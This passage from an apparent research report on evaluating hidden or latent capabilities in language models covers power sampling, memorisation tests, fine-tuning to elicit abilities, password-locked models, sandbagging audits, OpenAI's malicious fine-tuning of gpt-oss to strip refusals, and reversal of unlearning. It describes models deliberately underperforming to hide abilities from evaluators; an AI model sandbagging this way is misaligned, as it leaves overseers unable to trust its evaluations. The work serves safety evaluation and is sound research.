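Here p(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives a complete response y, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Karan and Du mostly set α to 4. A response that is twice as likely as another under the base model is then 16 times as likely under the sharpened distribution.

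Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. One begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and the other three begin with B and have a probability of 20% each. With α set to 4, the sharpened distribution gives the A response a probability of 84%. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 1/4 produces it only 16% of the time, because it sharpens the first-token probabilities, which are 40% for A and 60% for B.

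Calculating Z(x) would require adding up every possible response. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling when only the ratios between probabilities are known. It works as follows:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the rewritten text y′ in place of the current text y with probability min{1, [p(y′)^α · q(y|y′)] / [p(y)^α · q(y′|y)]}.
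4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rewrites, then add the next block.

The term q(y′|y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current text is y. It corrects for the fact that the algorithm proposes some texts more often than others.

The method needs no training, reward or correct answers, but it generates and discards many tokens. At the average MATH500 response length of 679 tokens, it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiplier grows in proportion to response length.

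Karan and Du compared the results with those of the same models after GRPO on maths problems. HumanEval consists of 164 short programming problems, and GPQA Diamond of 198 advanced science questions. The figures are percentages correct with one final response per problem:

| Base model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
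| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, sharpened sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from GRPO for both models. Low temperature alone, which needs no extra compute, recovered 67% for one and 54% for the other. Sharpened sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval, but this is less impressive because GRPO had trained the models on maths, not code. A third model in the study, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been through post-training, so its results are weak evidence about base models.

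### What the follow-ups found

Two studies from early 2026 broadly support these results. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the main conclusions, and *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy from a method 7 to 40 times faster.

Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gains. On MATH-500, the original algorithm beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points across three models, and the RL-trained versions scored about 10 points higher still. Part of the discrepancy comes from Zhang and colleagues' baseline, which already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's gains over low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 were 5.8 and 7.8 points.

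On the harder AIME problems, the algorithm did no better overall than always picking the most likely token. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Zhang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 3,072 in the original study. Long texts are harder for this kind of algorithm because they have many more possible rewrites. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the algorithm wastes computation by rewriting from random positions, because the choices that matter are concentrated at a few points where the model is uncertain.

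*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) questions the explanation for the gains. It shows that with realistic amounts of compute, the samplers do not reach the sharpened distribution and mostly keep the most probable texts they find. A simple procedure does almost as well. It writes 16 responses in parallel, and after every 64 tokens keeps the four most probable and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the procedure scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC* and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

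Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly. This is possible because the distribution is the optimal solution of the KL-penalised objective when the reward is β(α − 1) · ln p(y|x), which rewards the base model's own confidence instead of judged correctness. The only true base model in their study collapsed into overly short responses, because every extra token makes a text less probable. The imperfect samplers avoid this problem because they never get close to the sharpened distribution.

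Even the critical results show that an evaluator who samples a base model only at default settings can badly underestimate it. But sharpening is a poor way to look for rare abilities, because it makes unlikely answers even less likely. If the base model gives a correct answer one hundredth of the probability of a common wrong one, setting α to 4 reduces the ratio to one in a hundred million. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, eight sharpened attempts at each problem solved 400 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, while eight ordinary attempts solved 408. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) raises the related concern that less varied samples are less useful when combined. An evaluator who wants to rule out an ability should therefore also draw ordinary samples or measure the probabilities the model gives to known answers.

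### Memorised text as a case with a known answer

An evaluator usually doesn't know whether a base model has a hazardous ability, so they can't tell how often a test misses it. Memorised text is a useful check on the method, because the evaluator can look up what the training data contained.

The usual test for memorization gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text, picks the most likely token at every step, and checks whether the next 50 tokens match exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculated the probability of the exact continuation from its token probabilities, as Jones and colleagues did with harmful answers, and used it to calculate how many attempts would be needed to produce the continuation. In one of their examples, the exact continuation had a probability of 16.2%, so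 a user would need about six attempts on average. The usual test missed it because one token ranked second instead of first, and the generated text diverged from the training text after that.

Hayes and colleagues applied both tests to 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia, a family of open base models. The version with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 1.3% of the emails' continuations when the most likely token was always picked. The probability calculation gave 4.4% of the continuations at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts. That share was 0.3% for emails the model had never seen, so chance explains little of the result.

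With no limit on attempts, the rate rose to 9.04% for this model. For the version with 12 billion parameters, it rose from 3.07% on the usual test to 16.07%. These maximum rates are weaker evidence of memorisation, because they can include continuations that would take an impractical number of attempts to produce. Still, the usual test can rank models wrongly. On that test, Pythia 1B reproduced more memorised text than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, but GPT-Neo was more likely to reproduce training text at every number of attempts.

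*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same calculation to 200 books and 14 models. It counted a 50-token continuation as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of producing it. For Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.6% of random passages from a large book collection met this standard. Yet 91% of the first Harry Potter book lay in continuations with a probability of at least 1%, and 43% in those with at least 50%. An average over many items can therefore hide almost complete knowledge of one, a serious weakness in a hazard benchmark if that item is the dangerous one.

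To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues tested books published after the models' training. In one novel, every continuation except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability more than ten orders of magnitude below the threshold. A high probability is therefore strong evidence that the model memorised the passage, but a low one is harder to interpret. Giving the model up to 800 tokens of preceding text revealed more memorised passages, but parts of some training books still couldn't be extracted. The model may never have stored those parts, or it may need a different prompt, and knowing what was in the training data doesn't settle which.

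Cooper and colleagues tested only models that continue text, because the method suits those better than chatbots. The gaps in both studies are therefore differences between ways of measuring memorization, and do not show how much post-training hides. A developer with the weights of both the base and post-trained models can measure that by calculating the probability of the same known answer in each. The change in odds is the suppression factor, which an evaluator with only the post-trained model has to guess. To test for hazardous knowledge, the developer would use dangerous facts as the known answers, as Jones and colleagues did with two base models.

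### Long tasks with tools

Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, are the hardest to adapt. *APTBench* (2025) called it infeasible to run base models on them from start to finish, and used multiple-choice and text-completion questions instead. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on *APTBench*, found a way to do it in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They present each task as a log of thoughts, commands and results for the base model to continue.

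The log begins with three steps taken from an instruction-tuned model's attempt, such as listing the files in a project. Qin and colleagues checked that these steps did not reveal the solution. If the base model submits its work without changing anything, or keeps repeating a command, it gets one hint for each of these failures and no further help.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the best of six base models solved 37.7% in a single attempt with one scaffold. Results depended on the scaffold. Qwen3.5-9B-Base solved 21.9% with one and 33.0% with another. The weakest models were also inconsistent. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 24.2% of the problems at least once in eight attempts with the first scaffold, but solved none of them all eight times.

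Qin and colleagues also followed their own model through pretraining, and the results show that format is only part of the problem. By the end of the second stage, 97% of the model's tool calls were valid but it solved only 10% of the tasks, so an evaluator could not have blamed its failures on badly formatted commands. Its success rate rose to 27% in the third stage, after they added records of agents at work to the training data and extended the length of text the model could handle.

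The post-trained versions of two of the base models did much better:

| Result on SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
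| Produced no changes | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

This comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the base and post-trained models used different versions of the scaffold. But the gap for MiMo is large. The base model solved 59.4% of the tasks with eight attempts, fewer than the post-trained model solved with one. A developer who tested only the base model would have greatly underestimated how useful it would become for software work after further training.

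### Which test is more sensitive

A base model is the better place to look for an answer that post-training penalised, and a post-trained model for a task that depends on what post-training taught:

| Task | More sensitive test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact that safety training penalised | Base model, scored by probability | Training lowered the answer's probability but may have left the knowledge in place |
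| Solving a checkable problem in hundreds of attempts | Often the base model | It can produce a wider range of solutions, as Yue and colleagues found |
| Solving a checkable problem in one attempt | Post-trained model | Training made the solutions more reliable |
| Completing a long task with tools | Post-trained model, if it doesn't refuse | Training taught it to recover from errors and finish |

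A developer should therefore run both tests and take the better result for each task, since a success is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a failure is that it lacks one. Combining the two models can also be more informative. Zhang and colleagues ran a token-substitution experiment like the one in *Sparse but Critical*, with the RL-trained model supplying about 4% of the tokens in Qwen3-4B-Base's solutions. Within 256 attempts, this combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model alone.

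Testing both the base model and the post-trained model can still miss hazardous capabilities that require long tasks. The base model may lose track of the task before it reaches the dangerous part, and the post-trained model may refuse to start. Testing a helpful-only model can reveal much of what these tests miss, because it has the training in tool use without the refusals. If the developer has no such model, or if the model's post-training didn't cover the skills the task requires, the evaluator has to train the base model further to find out what it can do.

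## Further training as a test of absence

Unlike prompting, training changes a model's weights, so it can make a rare answer common and teach a base model the format and persistence that a long task requires. Evaluators can therefore run a stronger test by training the model on some tasks in a set and testing it on the rest. If the model still fails, refusals and badly formatted answers are no longer likely explanations, and the failure is better evidence that the ability is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

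### The premises of the test

Clymer divides that question into three premises in the Redwood Research analysis. He uses "underperformance" to mean any behaviour that keeps a model's evaluation score below what it could achieve.

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance, so the model gets a lower reward (or a higher loss) when it does worse than it can.
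3. Training removes the underperformance that the signal penalises.

Clymer writes about post-trained models, but the premises apply to base models too, because a base model may imitate a typical author instead of giving its best answer. A model that deliberately underperformed would also violate these premises, so the test gives less assurance about it.

Clymer worries about more ordinary failures. The first premise can fail because the training and test tasks differ. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly puts five in each set. If something holds the model back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test set, where training can't correct the problem directly. A larger pool of tasks would make this less likely, but expert-written hazard tasks are expensive. Developers also sometimes make the two sets different on purpose, because training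 on tasks too similar to the test could teach the model to pass it.

Poor demonstrations undermine the second premise. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples, so if it could already do better than the people who wrote them, training pushes it to do worse. Even good human work may be the wrong thing to imitate. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent trained to work like a person might give up a strategy that suits it better. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but the graders have to be able to recognise a good answer. Clymer notes that people can partly make up for this by concentrating their effort, such as spending a week on one action that an agent produces in five minutes.

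The third premise can fail because training is inefficient. A developer with only a handful of expert demonstrations may not have enough to bring out the ability. Rare failures are also hard to train away, because fixing a model's underperformance on one training task in a thousand barely changes the average loss, even though that task may be the dangerous one. Some abilities may not respond to this kind of training at all. Clymer's example is a future model that learns on the job for a month by updating an internal state. It might have learned to do this from training on shorter periods, while training over a whole month fails to converge.

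A developer who is 90% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should expect training to reveal an existing ability about 73% of the time. If the developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the ability was present, a failure after training lowers that chance to about 21%. This calculation assumes that a model without the ability would always fail. To replace the guess of 73% with a measurement, researchers need models that they know have a hidden ability.

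### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a capable language model on good answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. The resulting password-locked model performs like the weak model unless the prompt contains the password. Researchers then train it further without the password and measure how close its score without the password comes to its score with it.

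The main experiments covered programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In the programming experiment, the locked model had 7 billion parameters and imitated a model with 1 billion.

A few good demonstrations were often enough to unlock the models. On tasks that required long answers, training on a single demonstration for many rounds often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a full written answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a multiple-choice one. The correct choice among four options carries at most two bits of information.

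Training on one subject usually unlocked others. The researchers trained models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as one group of MMLU subjects, and then tested them on all the locked domains. Performance usually recovered as much as it did after training on every domain, though MMLU results varied by subject. This held even when each domain had its own password, but the models with several passwords were less securely locked to begin with, which may have made them easier to unlock. Training on a domain that had never been locked didn't unlock the others very well.

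The experiments also support Clymer's concern about demonstrations. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up outperforming Llama-7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password. Adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even good demonstrations can fail to recover the full ability if the model can't imitate them well. On the code-explanation task, training on reference answers left a large gap, probably because the hidden ability had come from a form of reinforcement learning that worked better than imitating those answers.

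When the researchers had no good demonstrations, they trained the model using its own attempts. In one method, the model wrote solutions to 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. Models locked into producing random tokens did not recover at all. Ordinary RLVR likewise fails to learn when every attempt in a group fails. In these cases training has nothing to reward, which can happen whether or not the model has the ability.

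Two features of these experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be for a naturally hidden ability. First, the researchers had trained the models to perform well on the same tasks they then locked, so the good behaviour was unusually prominent. Second, they locked most of the models by fine-tuning after pretraining. In a toy task with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small.

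A password-locked model also represents only hidden abilities that the right prompt would reveal. The experiments therefore help in judging whether a post-trained model still has an ability that its training covered up. They are less informative about a base model that has all the component skills for a task but has never combined them.

### What later tests changed

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with larger models and testers who didn't know which models were locked. The researchers came from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and locked two of them, both made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One locked model underperformed on many tasks, and the other only on a set of computer-security puzzles. A second team had 80 hours of work to find the locked models and could train the models further to do so.

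For each evaluation, the testers trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single successful solution by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. This restored the full performance of both locked models on the tasks they had been locked on, which supports the earlier finding that recovery can take very little data. But with two successes out of two, the true success rate could still be as low as 22% by the same 95% standard used for failed samples. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

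Training on a different task was less reliable. Training the broadly locked model on one solution to a science question raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 percentage points, but training the model locked only on those puzzles on other tasks made almost no difference. The testers had run out of time to set up training on tasks that use tools, so they relied on other tasks, saw no improvement on the security puzzles, and wrongly concluded that this second model was ordinary. When the researchers later trained it on a single solution to one of the puzzles, its score rose by about 35 points.

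Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most of the other evaluations got worse. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies had unlocked models this way, often with training data much closer to the tests. A helpful-only model therefore can't be assumed to be fully elicited, since removing refusals may leave other causes of poor performance in place.

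Ordinary models sometimes improved as well. One unlocked model gained 10 points on a set of advanced science questions after training on a single example. The testers therefore couldn't always tell a hidden ability from normal improvement. The distinction matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know how well a model can perform, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing underperformance may be more practical than detecting it.

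The method still needs a correct solution for the model to copy, and in open-ended research there may be nobody who can supply one. Reasoning models also develop their own styles of working, which examples from another model could disrupt.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI applied this kind of test before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, trying to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

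OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker could do a lot of further post-training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played this role themselves, using the training system OpenAI used for its reasoning models. This was a strong choice under Clymer's substitution argument, because few attackers in 2025 would have had better tools.

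The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. For biology, they then trained the model with a web browser on public, internal and synthetic data. They put extra effort into training it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill on which it was furthest behind human experts.

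They compared the result with three open-weight models and with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3. Their own four tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, troubleshooting and long answers about biological risk. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with them on four more.

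| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Worse | No clear difference from the three models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Better than the three models |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | About the same | Roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

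On Gryphon Free Response, a long-answer test, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After further training, the model did better than the experts, so the released model's score would have been misleading as a measure of its capability. The further-trained model still fell short of the expert level at finding mistakes in protocols, despite the extra training data.

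Wallace and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which the model answers a multiple-choice question many times and the most common answer counts, but this did not improve the scores. Voting helps only if the correct answer is already the most common one. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. The unchanged scores therefore do not rule out that the model occasionally gave correct answers that voting discarded.

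In cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for testing. Training improved the score on these by less than the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. On five simulated networks that required longer sequences of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

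Other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successes and choosing the best of several proposed actions, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results of repeated attempts and used it to predict that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. This forecast depends on the shape of the curve they chose.

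### How far the failures support absence

The cybersecurity result is weaker evidence that the capability is absent than it seems. The model kept failing after further training, but it failed because it misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. These are failures of general agent skills, which the model had already been trained in extensively, so further training on security puzzles was unlikely to fix them. A better general training recipe might, and anyone with the weights could apply one later.

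The first premise was also in doubt. The training data contained many cryptography puzzles but no examples of finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software. The simulated networks required much longer plans than the training challenges did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was limited and their agent scaffolds were simple, and that more elaborate scaffolds have improved performance in other studies.

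The study also started from a near-final post-trained checkpoint rather than the base model. This was reasonable for deciding whether to release the post-trained weights, because an attacker would start from those. It also let the fine-tuned model benefit from OpenAI's existing training in reasoning and tool use. But it does not directly test what someone could build from the base model. Post-training may have made some useful answers too rare for reinforcement learning to find, or damaged abilities that different training would have preserved.

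Someone who starts from either set of weights could also continue pretraining. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets when pretraining gpt-oss. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose pretraining data had not been reduced in this way, after training both in the same way to stop refusing. The two performed similarly in biology, relative to their general ability. The researchers took this as a hint that more biology text might not bring quick gains. However, the models may have differed in other ways, and the researchers list further pretraining among the methods that could have exceeded their results.

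Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in their comparison for harm, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. For a claim about added risk, this error is on the cautious side. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. That conclusion needs much less evidence than a claim that the model lacks the capability. A series of releases could also add a lot of capability in total, even if each release added only a little.

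By 2026, guidance for open-weight releases had adopted worst-case testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, calls capability evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. It also calls for new tests when the post-training methods or tools change. Its example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, and the full weights became public only after safety evaluations. The framework does not specify whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning, so the example can't be compared with OpenAI's study.

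The framework also gives a reason to test against the most capable likely attacker even if most users have few resources. If a skilled team modifies the model once and shares the result, people who could never have done the training themselves can download it.

Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as a way to get tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract. Taken literally, this overstates what the method shows, because a score after further training is no more an upper bound than any other benchmark score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for analysis under malicious fine-tuning, but acknowledges that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

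### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Training may create the ability that the evaluator was looking for. A model trained to translate a language on a million examples learns the language at least partly from those examples, so passing a translation test afterwards does not show that the base model could translate.

Taylor and colleagues' experiments include a simple case of training that taught models to win a game. After training on a single game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models won nearly every game, including models with no hidden ability. The opponent always made the same moves in response, so a model could win by repeating the demonstration, without understanding the game.

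The locked models also often did better after training than they had with the password. For the one locked only on security puzzles, the password raised its score by 13 points, while training raised it by about 35. The extra 22 points might have come from something the demonstration taught, or from abilities that the original Llama model had but did not normally use. If they came from existing abilities, even the password score was too low to serve as a ceiling. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

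This objection weakens the evidence from a success much more than the evidence from a failure. A success after heavy training leaves open whether the base model already had the ability. A failure after the same training means that the training neither revealed the ability nor taught it, which is stronger evidence of absence than a failure after light training. An evaluator who mainly wants to rule out danger therefore has little reason to limit training for fear of teaching the model the ability, since an attacker with the weights could teach it too.

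The distinction between revealing an ability and teaching it matters for a claim about the base model itself, as opposed to what someone could make from it. One useful control is to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran a version of this control, applying the same adaptation methods to a pretrained Olmo3-7B model and to a copy with random weights. On GSM8K, a test of school-level maths, the pretrained model scored 67.6% and the random one 1.1%, so the high score evidently depended on pretraining. On a test of following instructions, the scores were 68.5% and 26.6%, so a model with no pretraining could pass a substantial part of that test.

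For a hazardous task, a randomly initialized model is a very weak comparison because it has no language ability. A better comparison would be a model of similar size whose pretraining data excluded the relevant subject. If this model and the ordinary one reached the same score after the same further training, the ability would likely have come from the further training data. If only the ordinary model succeeded, its pretraining must have contributed something, although that could be general biological knowledge rather than the specific dangerous skill.

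### Measuring what training adds

Another way to separate the two cases is to measure how much information adaptation adds. A short hint can't contain a large body of knowledge, so if one is enough to make a model perform well across many new problems, most of the necessary information must already be in the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn this idea into a definition.

A task T consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring the outputs. A program P solves the task at level δ if its average score is at least δ. The task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest such program:

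C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program can also have access to a model's weights, written θ. The weights don't count towards its length. This gives the conditional task complexity:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P_θ) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P_θ is the program that uses the weights. The information that the model contains about the task is the reduction in length that the weights make possible:

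I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Suppose that the shortest program for solving school-level maths problems with 70% accuracy is a billion bits long without a model, and 5,000 bits long with the model's weights. The model then contains nearly all the information the task requires. If the program were still almost a billion bits long with the weights, the model would contribute very little. This measure applies to both prompting and training, because a prompt, a set of training examples and a file of changed weights all have a length in bits. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that pretrained models make many complex tasks solvable with short programs.

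To estimate the conditional complexity, the researchers built programs of each kind and recorded their lengths and scores. Each length included the Python script, any training data or prompt text after compression, and any new weights, but not standard software libraries. In their best-known example, a 151-kilobyte program brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B model to 78.4% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, reached 72.2%. Without such programs, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

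This is good evidence that the 32-billion-parameter model already contained most of what it needed for the task. A few hundred bytes could hold a description of the task and some compressed examples, but not enough information to teach a model arithmetic and English.

Other pretrained models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores:

| Model and benchmark | Best score reached | Approximate program length |
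|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained, GSM8K | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained, instruction following | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3-3B, pretrained, GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

The pretrained versions of these two models were still far below their best scores with 12.5-kilobyte programs. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly changed the results, and SmolLM3 reached 82.8% on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making abilities easier to reach. However, the developers had included the training data for both benchmarks in post-training, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect.

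The information argument fails at 6.2 gigabytes because a program that long can replace the whole model. SmolLM3 has about three billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, so a complete set of weights takes up about 6 gigabytes. The program's success shows that a network of this size can do the task, but the program's length gives no evidence that the original weights contributed anything.

A short hazardous answer creates the same difficulty at a much smaller scale. If the answer to a question fits in two kilobytes, a program of 151 kilobytes could contain it. To prevent this, the allowed length has to be well below the length of the answer, or the task has to cover so many questions that the program can't contain all the answers.

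Program length also doesn't measure how hard a program is to find, because the researchers counted only the finished program, not the data and computing used to produce it. For mathematics, they could draw on 395,000 training examples while searching for a small set of weight changes. An attacker might similarly need a lot of money and expertise to produce a file of a few megabytes, but once made, the file is easy to share. Program length is therefore a better guide to how easily an ability can be spread than to how hard it is to find the first time.

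### Why a failed search can't prove absence

Task complexity has a precise definition, but no algorithm can calculate it for every task. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of these might run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Trying every program is also impossible in practice, since about 10^1312 programs have at most 4,358 bits.

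The program lengths found in experiments are therefore only upper limits on the complexity. A hundred training runs that all fail to reach a given score do not prove a lower limit.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their measure could help assess open-weight releases. If a model contains little information about an unsafe task, publishing its weights does not make the task much easier. But this information is the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model, and experiments can only bound each complexity from above. Because a program's length can't be negative, an upper bound on the complexity without the model is also an upper bound on the information. That bound is low only if a short program can do the task without the model, which no short program can if the task is complex. For a complex task, failing to find a short program that uses the model therefore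 doesn't guarantee that the model contains little information about the task, because such a program could still exist.

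## Whether an ability was hidden or removed

Two models that fail every question on a hazard test can need different amounts of training to pass it. The test records only outputs, and many different sets of weights give the same outputs. In one model, the layers that retrieve a fact may still work while a later step turns the result into a refusal, so training has to undo only that step. Another model may never have stored the fact, so training has to supply it.

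Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters. One was pretrained on ordinary web text, and the other on text in which harmful documents had been rewritten as safer text and refusals. After the same safety post-training, both did acceptably on safety benchmarks. Fine-tuning on school-level maths problems then raised the ordinary model's rate of harmful answers by 11.6 percentage points on average, while the other model largely kept refusing. Maths problems can't teach a model to answer harmful requests, so the ordinary model already had whatever it put into those answers before the fine-tuning.

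### Refused, suppressed and never learned

A model that fails a hazard test because of its training can be in one of three states:

- **Refused:** the model has the ability and declines to use it.
- **Suppressed:** the developer has applied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject. Many unlearning methods disrupt the model's internal activity when it reads about that subject.
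- **Never learned:** the developer filtered the subject out of the pretraining data.

Only filtering the pretraining data changes the base model. Refusal training and unlearning produce a new set of weights and leave the base model as it was, so when they cause a model to fail an evaluation, the failure is no evidence about the base model. Developers can also combine these methods. OpenAI both reduced the biology data for gpt-oss and trained the model to refuse.

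Refusals are easy to recognise in a model's answers. Suppressed knowledge can look the same as knowledge the model never learned, because in both cases the model attempts the question and gets it wrong. Further training can help distinguish them, because a few examples can bring back suppressed knowledge but can't teach a whole subject.

### Unlearning and its reversal

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at AISI, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The methods targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public four-way multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless proxy for bioweapons knowledge. The researchers saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one published by another group, for a total of 65 models.

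They then tried to bring the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's internal activity or its weights. The table shows the best version from each method. Guessing would give 25%.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model | Quality of long answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
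| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
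| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

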